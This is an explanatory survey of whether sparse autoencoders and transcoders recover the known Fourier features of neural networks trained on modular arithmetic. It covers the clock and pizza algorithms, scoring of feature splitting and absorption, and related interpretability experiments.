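# Do sparse autoencoders recover the known Fourier features of networks trained on group arithmetic?

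## Networks that learn group arithmetic, and the dictionaries used to read them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on another network's internal activations (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) to break them into simpler parts, called features. Most work with sparse autoencoders concerns large language models, for which researchers have no independent list of the true features. They nearly have such a list for networks trained on modular addition. A small network that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime tends to represent them as sine and cosine waves, and the possible waves can be derived mathematically. Researchers can therefore train a sparse autoencoder on such a network and compare the features it finds with these waves.

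### Groups and their waves

Addition modulo p is ordinary addition followed by taking the remainder after division by p. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under this operation, written Z_p. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. How a calculation is bracketed does not affect the result, one element (here 0) leaves every element unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The order of the two numbers does not matter in Z_p either, but order does matter in many groups, such as A4, the group of twelve rotations that carry a regular tetrahedron onto itself. A third of a turn about one corner and then a third of a turn about another gives a different result from the same two turns in the opposite order.

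A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every group element g so that the group operation becomes matrix multiplication: ρ(g ⋆ h) = ρ(g)ρ(h). It is irreducible if no change of coordinates breaks all its matrices into smaller independent blocks. The squares of the sizes of a group's irreducible representations add up to the number of elements in the group. For example, A4 has three irreducible representations of size 1 and one of size 3, and its 12 elements match 1² + 1² + 1² + 3² = 12.

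For Z_p every irreducible representation has size 1, which means one complex number per element, and a short calculation finds them all. Let z be the number that represents the element 1. Then z^a represents a, because a is 1 added to itself a times. Adding 1 to itself p times leads back to 0, so z^p must equal 1. The solutions are z = e^(2πik/p) for k = 0, 1, …, p − 1, and hence

ρ_k(a) = e^(2πika/p) = cos(2πka/p) + i sin(2πka/p).

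The waves cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) complete k cycles as a goes once around the integers mod p. Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine and, up to sign, the same sine, and k = 0 gives a constant. That leaves (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, or 56 for p = 113. Any function on Z_p is a weighted sum of these waves and the constant, so a network's weights can always be written this way, but researchers discovered that trained networks use only a few of the waves.

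### How a trained transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm by analysing a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. The network takes "a b =" as input, with p = 113, and outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. It has an embedding, four attention heads and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The training data held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted those pairs early on, but its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after roughly 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking.

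By then the network relied on five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues named its key frequencies. Write w for 2πk/113. For each key frequency the computation runs like this:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers form products of these waves and combine them into waves of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
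3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step is linear.
4. The logit for c adds up the results from all five frequencies.

All five waves reach their maximum of 1 at the correct c. A single wave would separate the right answer from wrong ones very poorly. For example, the k = 14 wave is still 0.998 at an answer that is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full cycle of 113. At the same answer, the waves for k = 35, 41, 42 and 52 are −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. With equal weights, the five waves therefore total about 1.4 at this wrong answer, compared with 5 at the right one.

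Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and activations. The Fourier transform of the embedding was appreciable at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later layers made significant use of five of them. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits can be built from ten directions in the space of neurons, to within 0.55% of its norm. Each key frequency has one cosine direction and one sine direction. Projecting the MLP activations onto any of the ten gives nearly a pure wave in a + b, which accounts for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. The following sections call the plane spanned by a key frequency's cosine and sine directions a frequency plane. As a + b runs through its 113 values, the activations trace an approximate circle in each frequency plane.

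Fits of this kind could still describe a pattern the network doesn't use, so the ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the projection of the MLP activations onto the ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed that projection and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

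The results are less clean for single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance, but it explains 85% or less for the other 79.

Later papers report similar waves in other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a sparse Fourier representation at every stage of the computation in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, treat convergence to the Fourier strategy in transformers and recurrent networks as an established result. A transformer in *Assign and Add* (2026) contains a neuron whose input values, over all pairs of operands, almost exactly match the predicted wave pattern for k = 11, though this is only one illustrated example.

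The number of frequencies a network learns varies with the set-up. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a plain two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights formed a cosine of one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies.

### Why the waves can serve as an answer key

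Measurements on particular networks don't show whether training must produce the waves or only happened to produce them in those networks. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the claim that training must produce them, for every finite group. Each neuron in their network adds one weight for the left element and one for the right, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer. Each neuron's three sets of weights are therefore three functions on the group.

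The theorem shows that, in the limit of long training, all three functions keep only the components of a single non-trivial irreducible representation and its dual, with probability one over the random starting weights. (For a wave of frequency k, the dual has frequency p − k.) In Z_p, every neuron therefore ends up with one frequency. When the representation's matrices are larger than 1 × 1, the three remaining coefficient matrices also have rank one, so each neuron uses only a small part of the representation.

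The reason is easiest to see in Z_p. Training increases an energy. Once the phases line up, this energy is the sum over frequencies of the product of three amplitudes, one from each function. The total squared amplitude of each function stays fixed. If a neuron with all its amplitude at one frequency has energy 1, then a neuron with its squared amplitude split equally between two frequencies has energy 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71. Such mixtures can be equilibria, but they are unstable, and He and colleagues show that a random start almost never leads to them.

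The assumptions are strict:

- The activation is a square instead of a ReLU.
- The training data contain every pair of elements, each entered as a separate symbol with no built-in structure.
- Weight vectors keep unit length and move by gradient flow, the continuous idealisation of gradient descent.
- The output scale is small and fixed, which lets the proof replace the true loss by a simpler one.

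The last item leaves a gap, because He and colleagues bound the distance between training on the true loss and training on the simpler one over any finite time, whereas the single-representation result holds under the simpler loss as time goes to infinity. Strictly, then, the theorem does not cover the 2023 transformer, which had attention and ReLU neurons and was trained on 30% of the pairs.

Experiments narrow that gap somewhat. In the 2025 work, replacing the ReLU of a trained network with a square or an absolute value left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with a purely odd function such as x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%. The 2026 paper also trains networks on a non-commutative group of 21 elements, with irreducible representations of sizes 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Its heatmaps show the predicted pattern, in which one representation and its dual survive in each neuron. *Alternating Gradient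 Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate theory that also derives Fourier features, for quadratic networks that start from very small weights. It predicts that the features appear one after another, in decreasing order of coefficient magnitude.

The derivation for an idealised network and the measurements on real ones agree on single frequencies. A Fourier transform of the weights or activations also gives the directions of the waves without using a sparse autoencoder, as an independent answer key requires. The waves may not be the only fair answer, though, particularly for permutation groups, where cosets (a subgroup shifted by a group element) offer a rival description.

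### Sparse autoencoders, TopK and transcoders

We don't know in advance which features a language model has learned, and single neurons are a poor guide to them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. If only a few features are present on any given input, a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions might recover them.

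A sparse autoencoder does this with one hidden layer. For an activation vector x it computes a code c and a reconstruction x̂:

c = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Ψc,

and training minimises

½‖x − Ψc‖² + λ‖c‖₁.

Each entry of c is a latent, which is active when its value is above zero. Each column of Ψ is an atom, a direction of length 1 that the corresponding latent adds to the reconstruction. The M atoms form the dictionary, and M is the dictionary size. In the loss, the squared term measures the reconstruction error, and ‖c‖₁, or L1, is the sum of the latents' values. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. The atoms' length is fixed because training could otherwise halve every latent's value and double every atom, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

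Published versions add small refinements. For example, Bricken and colleagues subtract a learned bias from x and add it back at the end. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP of 512 neurons, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. The transformer that adds modulo 113 also has 512 MLP neurons, but it has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so it can produce at most that many different activation vectors where the answer is read. A dictionary of 16,384 latents, a mid-range size for Bricken and colleagues, would have more latents than this network has inputs.

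The L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute for penalizing L0, the number of active latents, which is the real quantity of interest. Suppose x is a single feature of strength s, and one atom points exactly along it. The loss is then ½(s − c)² + λc, which is minimized at c = s − λ, so the penalty shrinks c below s even when the atom's direction is perfect.

The TopK variant avoids the shrinkage. It keeps the largest k entries of the code, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone:

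c = TopK(Wx + b).

This k is a number of latents, unrelated to the frequency k. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the TopK step for image data. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Many implementations also apply a ReLU to rule out negative values; *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies it before the TopK step.

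Gao and colleagues warn that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing atoms densely everywhere, without revealing any structure. On a network with only 12,769 inputs, an autoencoder could come close to this extreme, so low reconstruction error alone does not show that it has found the Fourier features.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to predict the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input:

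‖MLP(x) − Ψc‖² + λ‖c‖₁, with c = ReLU(Wx + b),

leaving aside an output bias. W therefore reads the layer's input, while the atoms lie in the space of its output. In a blind comparison on a language model with 410 million parameters, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder. For modular addition the difference in target could matter more than those similar scores suggest, because the MLP does part of the multiplication that turns waves of a and b into waves of a + b. A transcoder would have to imitate that step as well as describe its result.

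### Splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder can divide features in unhelpful ways even when the true features are well defined. Bricken and colleagues found that as dictionaries grew, one feature could split into several latents, each covering part of its range, and they called this feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Splitting need not be harmful, since the parts may be meaningful and together still cover the whole feature.

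Absorption is more misleading. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in a language model's sparse autoencoder that was active on words beginning with S, but not on the word "short". A more specific latent for "short" supplied the "starts with S" contribution instead. Someone who looked only at the general latent's typical examples would believe it tracked the first letter and miss the exception.

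The sparsity penalty favors absorption. If two features are at right angles, each has strength 1, and the specific one never occurs without the general one, then a code with a latent for each sums to 2 when both are present. A single latent whose direction points halfway between them reproduces the same activation exactly with a value of √2, about 1.41, so the merged code has both fewer active latents and a smaller sum. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in synthetic data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature was made to depend on another, absorption appeared in that pair but did not affect the other two.

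The synthetic result shows that sparse autoencoders can fail to recover features even when those features are known, linear and sparse. Modular addition raises a further difficulty because the waves are not the only set of functions that completely describes a sum. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) explains that the functions that depend only on a + b and average to zero form a space of dimension p − 1. The waves span this space, but so do the indicator functions for each value of the sum, with their means subtracted.

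Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, draw a related distinction for curved shapes in activation space, of which a circle is the simplest. A few atoms can span the plane that contains the circle, or many atoms can each cover a short stretch of the circle. Atoms that span the frequency planes would match the known Fourier features. Atoms that each cover a short stretch could also reconstruct the activations well, but a researcher would still have to identify the wave from them.

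## What counts as a true feature, and how recovery is scored

A useful score must distinguish frequency planes from short arcs of a circle. It must also use the true features of the layer being tested, because a network that adds modulo p has different Fourier features at its input, in its hidden layer and at its output.

### The waves at each layer

At the embedding, the true features are waves in one operand, and each frequency places the numbers on a circle. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the output weights for the p answers usually lie on a circle too. This contradicts neural collapse, a general theory of trained classifiers, which predicts that the weights span p − 1 dimensions, with a separate direction for each answer. If neural collapse held here, element latents would be the true features to recover.

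The number of circles varies between networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) analyzes the Fourier transform of embeddings from networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the energy (the total of the squared coefficients) in a transformer but about 75% in two MLPs, with one training run for each network. For those MLPs, counting only five planes as true features would leave out about a quarter of what a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct.

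McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies a network uses from nearly all of them to a handful. They also proved that a few frequencies are enough. For p = 113, their bound implies that with six random frequencies, there is a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score. Researchers still have to identify each network's key frequencies from its own Fourier transform.

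In the hidden layer, the waves depend on both operands. Before the ReLU, most neurons in the first hidden layer have what McCracken and colleagues call the simple form, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), with one frequency and two phases. The nonlinearity then mixes the two waves. Squaring shows what comes out, with x = wa and y = wb:

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) + ½cos 2x + ½cos 2y.

Only cos(x + y) depends on the sum alone, and it accounts for two fifths of the variance. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* gives the same share for an ideal network with squared activations. In trained ReLU networks modulo 31, the measured share was much smaller, rising from about 0.02 to 0.12 as accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. So a latent that follows a − b can describe the hidden layer correctly, even though the answer doesn't depend on a − b.

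At the output, the relevant features are the Fourier features of a + b. *Beyond Neural Collapse* notes that the output weights usually settle into a circle before the embedding does, so a partly trained network may have usable ground-truth features only at the output.

### Why the target is a plane

Suppose u and v are the cosine and sine directions for one frequency w, so that the embedding of a is cos(wa)u + sin(wa)v. If we rotate both directions by an angle θ within their plane to get u′ and v′, the same embedding equals cos(wa − θ)u′ + sin(wa − θ)v′, which has the same form. We therefore have no basis in the activations for preferring u to u′, and the cosine direction looks special only because we start counting at a = 0.

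A score based on matching single directions therefore gives arbitrary results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses one such score on synthetic data. It finds the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any atom, then averages these values over the true directions. This works well when the data come from separate directions. But three atoms spaced 120° apart in a frequency plane can reproduce every point of the circle with non-negative latents, and their score against u and v still ranges from 0.68 to 0.97 depending only on their rotation.

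Scoring against the plane removes this problem. To find the plane for frequency k at the output, average the activations over all pairs with the same sum s, multiply by cos(ws) or sin(ws), and add up over s. The two resulting vectors span the plane. If P_k is the projection onto it, the share of an atom d in plane k is

‖P_k d‖² / ‖d‖²,

and the atom's purity is its largest share over the key frequencies. The shares add up to at most 1 if the planes are at right angles. Overlapping planes would count part of an atom twice, so it is worth checking the angles first.

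Two dimensions per frequency are too few in some hidden layers. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the inputs to simple neurons of one frequency fill two dimensions if each neuron has equal phases for a and b, and four if the phases are independent. They found both cases in networks trained modulo 59. In two kinds of transformer and in an MLP that adds the two embeddings, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance within a frequency. In an MLP that receives the embeddings side by side, four components explained about 25% each. For that MLP, P_k has to project onto all four dimensions, or atoms would score lower for representing waves that the network contains.

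### Atoms and latents can score differently

Purity describes the direction that a latent writes. The inputs on which the latent is active need a separate score. Let f(s) be the latent's value when the sum is s, and let F(j) be its discrete Fourier transform, the sum over s of f(s)e^(−2πijs/p). The latent's share at frequency k is

2|F(k)|² / Σ_{j≠0} |F(j)|².

In a hidden layer, f depends on a and b separately, and the transform runs over both.

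The table shows four cases for p = 113, assuming five key frequencies, circles of equal size, and planes at right angles. The values are calculated, not measured on a trained autoencoder.

| Latent | Purity of its atom | Its largest frequency share | Sums on which it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom in one plane, latent follows half a wave | 1 | 0.84 | about half |
| Atom in one plane, one of eight evenly spaced | 1 | 0.43 | about a quarter |
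| Atom mixing two frequencies equally | 0.5 | 0.37 | about half |
| Element latent | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 of 113 |

Even the cleanest latent has a frequency share below 1. Its value can't be negative, so the negative half of the cosine is clipped, which moves about 15% of the variance to frequency 2k. With eight atoms in the same plane, each latent has a narrower peak, and its largest share drops to 0.43, although every atom still lies exactly in the plane. The atom that mixes two frequencies has a share of 0.5 in each of two planes. If its latent is computed by projecting onto the same direction, clipping leaves 0.37 at each frequency and moves the rest to their sums and differences.

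The element latent is the extreme case. Its best atom points to where the activations lie for one sum, which has an equal component in each of the five planes, so its purity is 1/5. The latent is as sparse as possible over inputs, but its transform has the same size at all 56 frequencies, so each has a share of 1/56. An uncertainty principle makes this trade-off unavoidable: for any function on Z_p that is not identically zero, the number of non-zero values times the number of non-zero Fourier coefficients is at least p. A low L0 therefore does not imply a simple frequency spectrum.

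Purity alone would also fail for a network with a single key frequency, because all its activations would lie in one plane and even an element latent's atom would have purity 1. Only the transform of the latent's activations would show that it responds to one sum.

### Tests for recovery and failure

With both scores, the usual words for success and failure become tests. The cut-offs are choices, and a careful experiment would vary them.

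- A key frequency counts as recovered if the latents whose atoms have purity of at least 0.9 in its plane can, by themselves, reconstruct at least 90% of the variance in that plane.
- A recovered frequency counts as split if a typical one of those latents is active on a third of the sums or fewer. With evenly spaced atoms and two active at a time, this means six or more atoms in the plane.
- To test for absorption, fit a clipped wave to a latent with a pure atom, and find the inputs where the fit exceeds half its peak but the latent is zero. Absorption has occurred if another latent, active on at most a quarter as many inputs, supplies at least half of the missing contribution along the first latent's atom.
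- An active latent counts as spurious if its atom's purity is below 0.9 and no frequency has a share of 0.8 or more in its activations.

The last cut-off is 0.8 because even a perfect half-wave would fail at 0.9. Under these tests, a dictionary with eight pure atoms per plane recovers every frequency but splits each one across several atoms. A dictionary of element latents recovers nothing, however well it reconstructs the activations. A mixed dictionary could show absorption, where an element latent for the sum c is active in place of every wave latent that should be active at c.

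### Controls

Some of these results can arise by chance. Random directions in a space of 512 neurons are an easy comparison to beat, because their average share in any one plane is only 2/512. A fairer control uses random directions from the ten dimensions spanned by five key planes. Their purity averages 0.46, well above the 0.2 of an element latent. It exceeds 0.5 for 31% of directions and 0.9 for about one in 2,000. A dictionary of 16,384 such random atoms would therefore contain about eight with purity above 0.9, so the recovery test also requires reconstruction.

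An untrained network is a second control, and results from language models show why it matters. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model explain a sample of 100 latents per autoencoder, then scored how well it could use each explanation to judge which marked words really activated the latent. In many settings, trained and random networks scored similarly, especially among the larger models. Heap and colleagues also tried replacing the word embeddings with fresh noise at every occurrence. Scores then fell close to chance, so the method can give low scores when there is nothing consistent to find.

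Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, whereas those in the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude only that these average scores can't show whether autoencoders learn anything from training. They also cite an experiment on chess in which autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones, so the language result may not apply to every kind of data.

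In modular addition, a token-specific latent would be one that responds to a single number. An untrained embedding gives each number a random vector, and the five strongest frequencies would hold only about a tenth of the embedding's energy. An autoencoder trained on that embedding would probably learn one latent per number, so finding such latents in the trained network would be weak evidence of what training added.

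The third control is a network that has memorised its training pairs without learning to add. Manir and Rupa produced such networks by setting the weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) to 0.00001 for their MLP, or 0.01 for their transformer. With these settings, all three runs fitted the training data but failed to generalise within 400,000 steps. Raising the MLP's weight decay to 0.002 stopped it from fitting the data at all, so a network trained that way would be useless as a control.

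An earlier checkpoint of a network that later generalises is more convenient but riskier, because it may already contain the features it should lack, even if its test accuracy is poor. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes how Nanda and colleagues split training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, and the waves can form before test accuracy improves. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, new output weights, fitted to the hidden layer using only the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did.

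### Clocks and pizzas

The tests so far depend on knowing what a correct latent looks like. Researchers broadly agree that the embedding and the output contain circles at a few frequencies. They disagree about how the network computes the output from the embedding, and the answer affects what a correct latent in the hidden layer should do.

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, now known as the clock, multiplies waves of a and b to get waves of a + b. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different method in a transformer with constant attention, trained modulo 59. It averages the two embeddings, so that the result lies inside the circle instead of on it. The network then works out which slice of the disc contains the average, hence the name pizza. The average lies at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, and the logits carry the same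 factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This method can't distinguish pairs such as (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) on a clock face, which have different sums but the same midpoint, at the centre. Zhong and colleagues tested the account by reducing the embedding to one circle at a time. For each of three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with all three, because each circle distinguishes pairs that the others can't. A transformer with ordinary attention reached 100% with its three main circles.

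"The Clock and the Pizza" also proposes a measure called distance irrelevance, which divides the spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same a − b by their spread over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

The factor in a − b lowers the frequency share of correct latents in a pizza network. In a clock network, a clean half-wave latent has a share of 0.84 at the sum frequency. Multiplying the same latent by the pizza factor reduces the share to about 0.60. The atom's purity stays at 1, so the latent isn't spurious, but scoring by frequency share alone would reject every correct latent in a pizza network.

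It is also unclear which planes belong in the key for the pizza networks. Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles in the embedding that seem to be left over from earlier in training. The network reached 99.7% accuracy using only the three main circles, but 16.7% using only the extra ones. An atom in one of the extra planes describes the embedding correctly but has little to do with how the network adds. It makes sense to count these planes when scoring the embedding, and to report separately which planes the network relies on, as determined by ablation.

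In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm. They analysed the pizza and clock networks published by Zhong's group and found nearly identical discs at the input to the hidden neurons of both. Hundreds of newly trained networks provided further evidence. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close, and this dependence on a − b was supposed to distinguish pizzas from clocks. They concluded that the clock representation is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally at this layer.

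The evidence for a shared disc in the first layer is strong, but the data don't fully support the claim of a single algorithm. The theorem that excludes the clock assumes simple neurons, which contain no products of waves in a and b, although those products define a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves report that some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b. Their tables show that the two kinds of transformer differ greatly in how symmetrically the logits respond to changes in the two embeddings, although this measure can't classify every network correctly. For scoring, measuring the dependence on a − b in each network is safer than inferring it from the architecture.

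### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues describe neurons by the sets of numbers on which they are active. For frequency k, they choose a step d so that kd leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, which means that moving by d shifts the wave by only 1/p of a cycle. An approximate coset is a run of numbers spaced d apart that extends at least one step on each side of a central number c, such as c − d, c, c + d. They prove that a simple neuron in the first layer is active on an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and that later neurons are active on combinations of such sets.

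For k = 14 and p = 113 again, the step is −8, and the wave cos(2π·14s/113) is positive on 57 of the 113 sums, which form a single run in steps of 8. So for a prime modulus, the coset account describes the positive half of a wave as a set and adds no new directions.

The account has more content when the modulus has factors. Modulo 66, McCracken and colleagues found that networks preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, whose waves take equal values on every member of an exact coset. But they saw no meaningful difference between neurons at those frequencies and the rest. (In permutation groups, exact cosets are a more serious rival.)

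Even for a prime modulus, whether a latent counts as a true feature can depend on whether true features are defined as sets or as waves. If they are sets, short pieces of a circle are features in their own right, and splitting is no longer a failure. For example, a latent that is active on only the three sums c − 8, c and c + 8 fits the definition of an approximate coset for k = 14, so it is a true feature under that definition. It is spurious by the wave tests, however. The latent's largest frequency share is 0.05, and its best atom has shares of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.27 in the planes for k = 14, 42 and 41, because a step of 8 barely moves the first two waves and moves the third only moderately.

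## What has been measured on networks with known periodic features

The most direct test would train sparse autoencoders on a modular-addition network at many settings and score their atoms against the key frequencies. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Two arXiv searches in October 2026 found none. One combined sparse autoencoders with modular addition and Fourier features, and the other combined them with grokked modular arithmetic. The searches did not cover theses, forum posts or code repositories, and neither concerned transcoders or other groups, so a small test could well exist.

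Four published experiments come close to testing whether sparse autoencoders recover known Fourier features. Two train sparse dictionaries on modular arithmetic but don't compare the dictionary atoms with those features. The Local Interaction Basis experiment of 2024 makes that comparison but uses a method that isn't sparse. A study from May 2026 trains sparse autoencoders on networks built from sine waves, but those networks reproduce pictures instead of doing arithmetic.

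### Two sparse dictionaries trained on modular arithmetic

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests a method meant for language models on a one-layer transformer that performs modular addition. The method trains a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that encodes the activations of several layers into a single code and reconstructs them all from it. The goal is for each MLP neuron to take nearly all its input from one latent at a time, which would make the neuron's behaviour easy to predict from the code.

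A latent j with value u_j and atom d_j at the layer below the neurons adds u_j(W_in d_j)_n to the input of neuron n, where W_in holds the neurons' input weights. For each network input, the neuron's dominant latent is the one with the largest contribution in absolute value. Training penalizes the other contributions in proportion to their average size.

On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the penalty raised the dominant latent's average share from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising the share to 92% increased the loss by only 25%. On the modular-addition transformer, the loss rose steeply once the share passed 60%. According to the paper, this is because each neuron carries at least a sine and a cosine component with independent information, so no single latent can dominate.

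That explanation looks incomplete. Suppose a neuron receives a wave in one variable through a cosine latent and a sine latent, with a second pair for negative values. Averaged over all phases, the larger contribution makes up about 78% of the total, so shares above 60% would be possible. The limit is lower if the neuron adds a wave in a to an equally large wave in b. Even if a single element latent supplies each wave, the larger contribution averages only two thirds of the total, and splitting each wave into sine and cosine lowers the share further. We would therefore expect a breakdown at roughly 60% whether the crosscoder had learned element latents or waves. The experiment suggests that several latents have to act on a neuron at once, but it doesn't identify those latents by comparing atoms with Fourier directions.

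Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, trained a TopK autoencoder with 512 latents and k = 32 on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) of two-layer transformers that had learned arithmetic modulo 97. The operations were addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², and Xu trained each network with three random seeds.

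Xu wanted to explain how the weights change during training, which they do mostly along a few leading directions. For each of the top three directions, Xu listed the 20 autoencoder latents that changed most when the weights were nudged along it. Xu then measured the overlap between lists as the number of latents on both divided by the number on either. The overlap ranged from 0.25 for addition (about eight shared latents) to 0.60 for subtraction (about 15).

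The overlaps for the leading directions never exceeded the average for random directions in weight space on the same operation, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.83 across operations. They look large compared with the overlap between two lists drawn at random from 512 latents, which would share fewer than one latent on average. Xu concludes that the autoencoder's features do not capture the structure of the training directions.

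This negative result concerns training directions and leaves open whether sparse autoencoders recover Fourier features. The overlap depends on which latents change, not on which sums activate them, so a dictionary whose latents each represented a single frequency could give the same numbers. The network did have periodic structure to recover. When Xu grouped the effect of each nudge by the value of a + b and took a Fourier transform, the three leading directions for addition all peaked at frequency 25 or 26. The peak held up to 40% of the power, compared with about 2% if power were spread equally across frequencies.

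A score could easily miss waves like these by looking for them in the wrong variable. In the multiplication network, the natural waves are in the exponent, because every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5 and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 96. When Xu switched from the product to its exponent, the largest share at a single frequency rose from 0.054 to 0.32 for the first training direction. A researcher who scored a perfect dictionary for this network against waves in the product would wrongly call it a failure.

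### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) compared learned directions with the known Fourier features. They trained five transformers with different random seeds, copying the design that Nanda and colleagues used for addition modulo 113. All five reached 100% accuracy on both training and unseen pairs.

The Local Interaction Basis, or LIB, is a new set of coordinates for each layer's activations. It has no more directions than the layer has dimensions, and nothing in the method pushes activations towards zero. LIB looks for directions that matter to the next layer and that affect as few of its features as possible. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards:

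1. Centre the layer's activations and find their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Drop any direction with almost no variance and rescale the others to variance 1.
2. For every input x, compute the Jacobian J(x). Its entry J_ij is the rate at which feature i of the next layer changes as the current activations move along direction j.
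3. Form the matrix M_jj′, the average over inputs of Σ_i J_ij(x)J_ij′(x). Its eigenvectors are the new directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly a direction affects the next layer.
4. Drop directions whose eigenvalue is practically zero, and multiply each of the others by the square root of its eigenvalue.

LIB uses the principal components at the last layer without rescaling them, because no later layer exists. Principal component analysis (PCA) was also the baseline for the other layers.

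To score a direction, Bushnaq and colleagues computed its value for all 12,769 pairs and took a two-dimensional Fourier transform. They then recorded the share of its variance explained by a single term, such as a cosine of w(a + b) with any phase. Because the phase is free, rotating a direction within its frequency plane does not change the score. They scored 30 directions per network, the ten most important at each of three points (after the embedding, after attention and just before the output weights). The table gives the number of directions with more than 90% of their variance in one term.

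| Seed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

About half the directions were clean with either method. LIB's small lead came entirely from the layer after the embedding in seed 4. Over the other four seeds, PCA had 63 clean directions and LIB had 61. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB had no consistent advantage on this measure.

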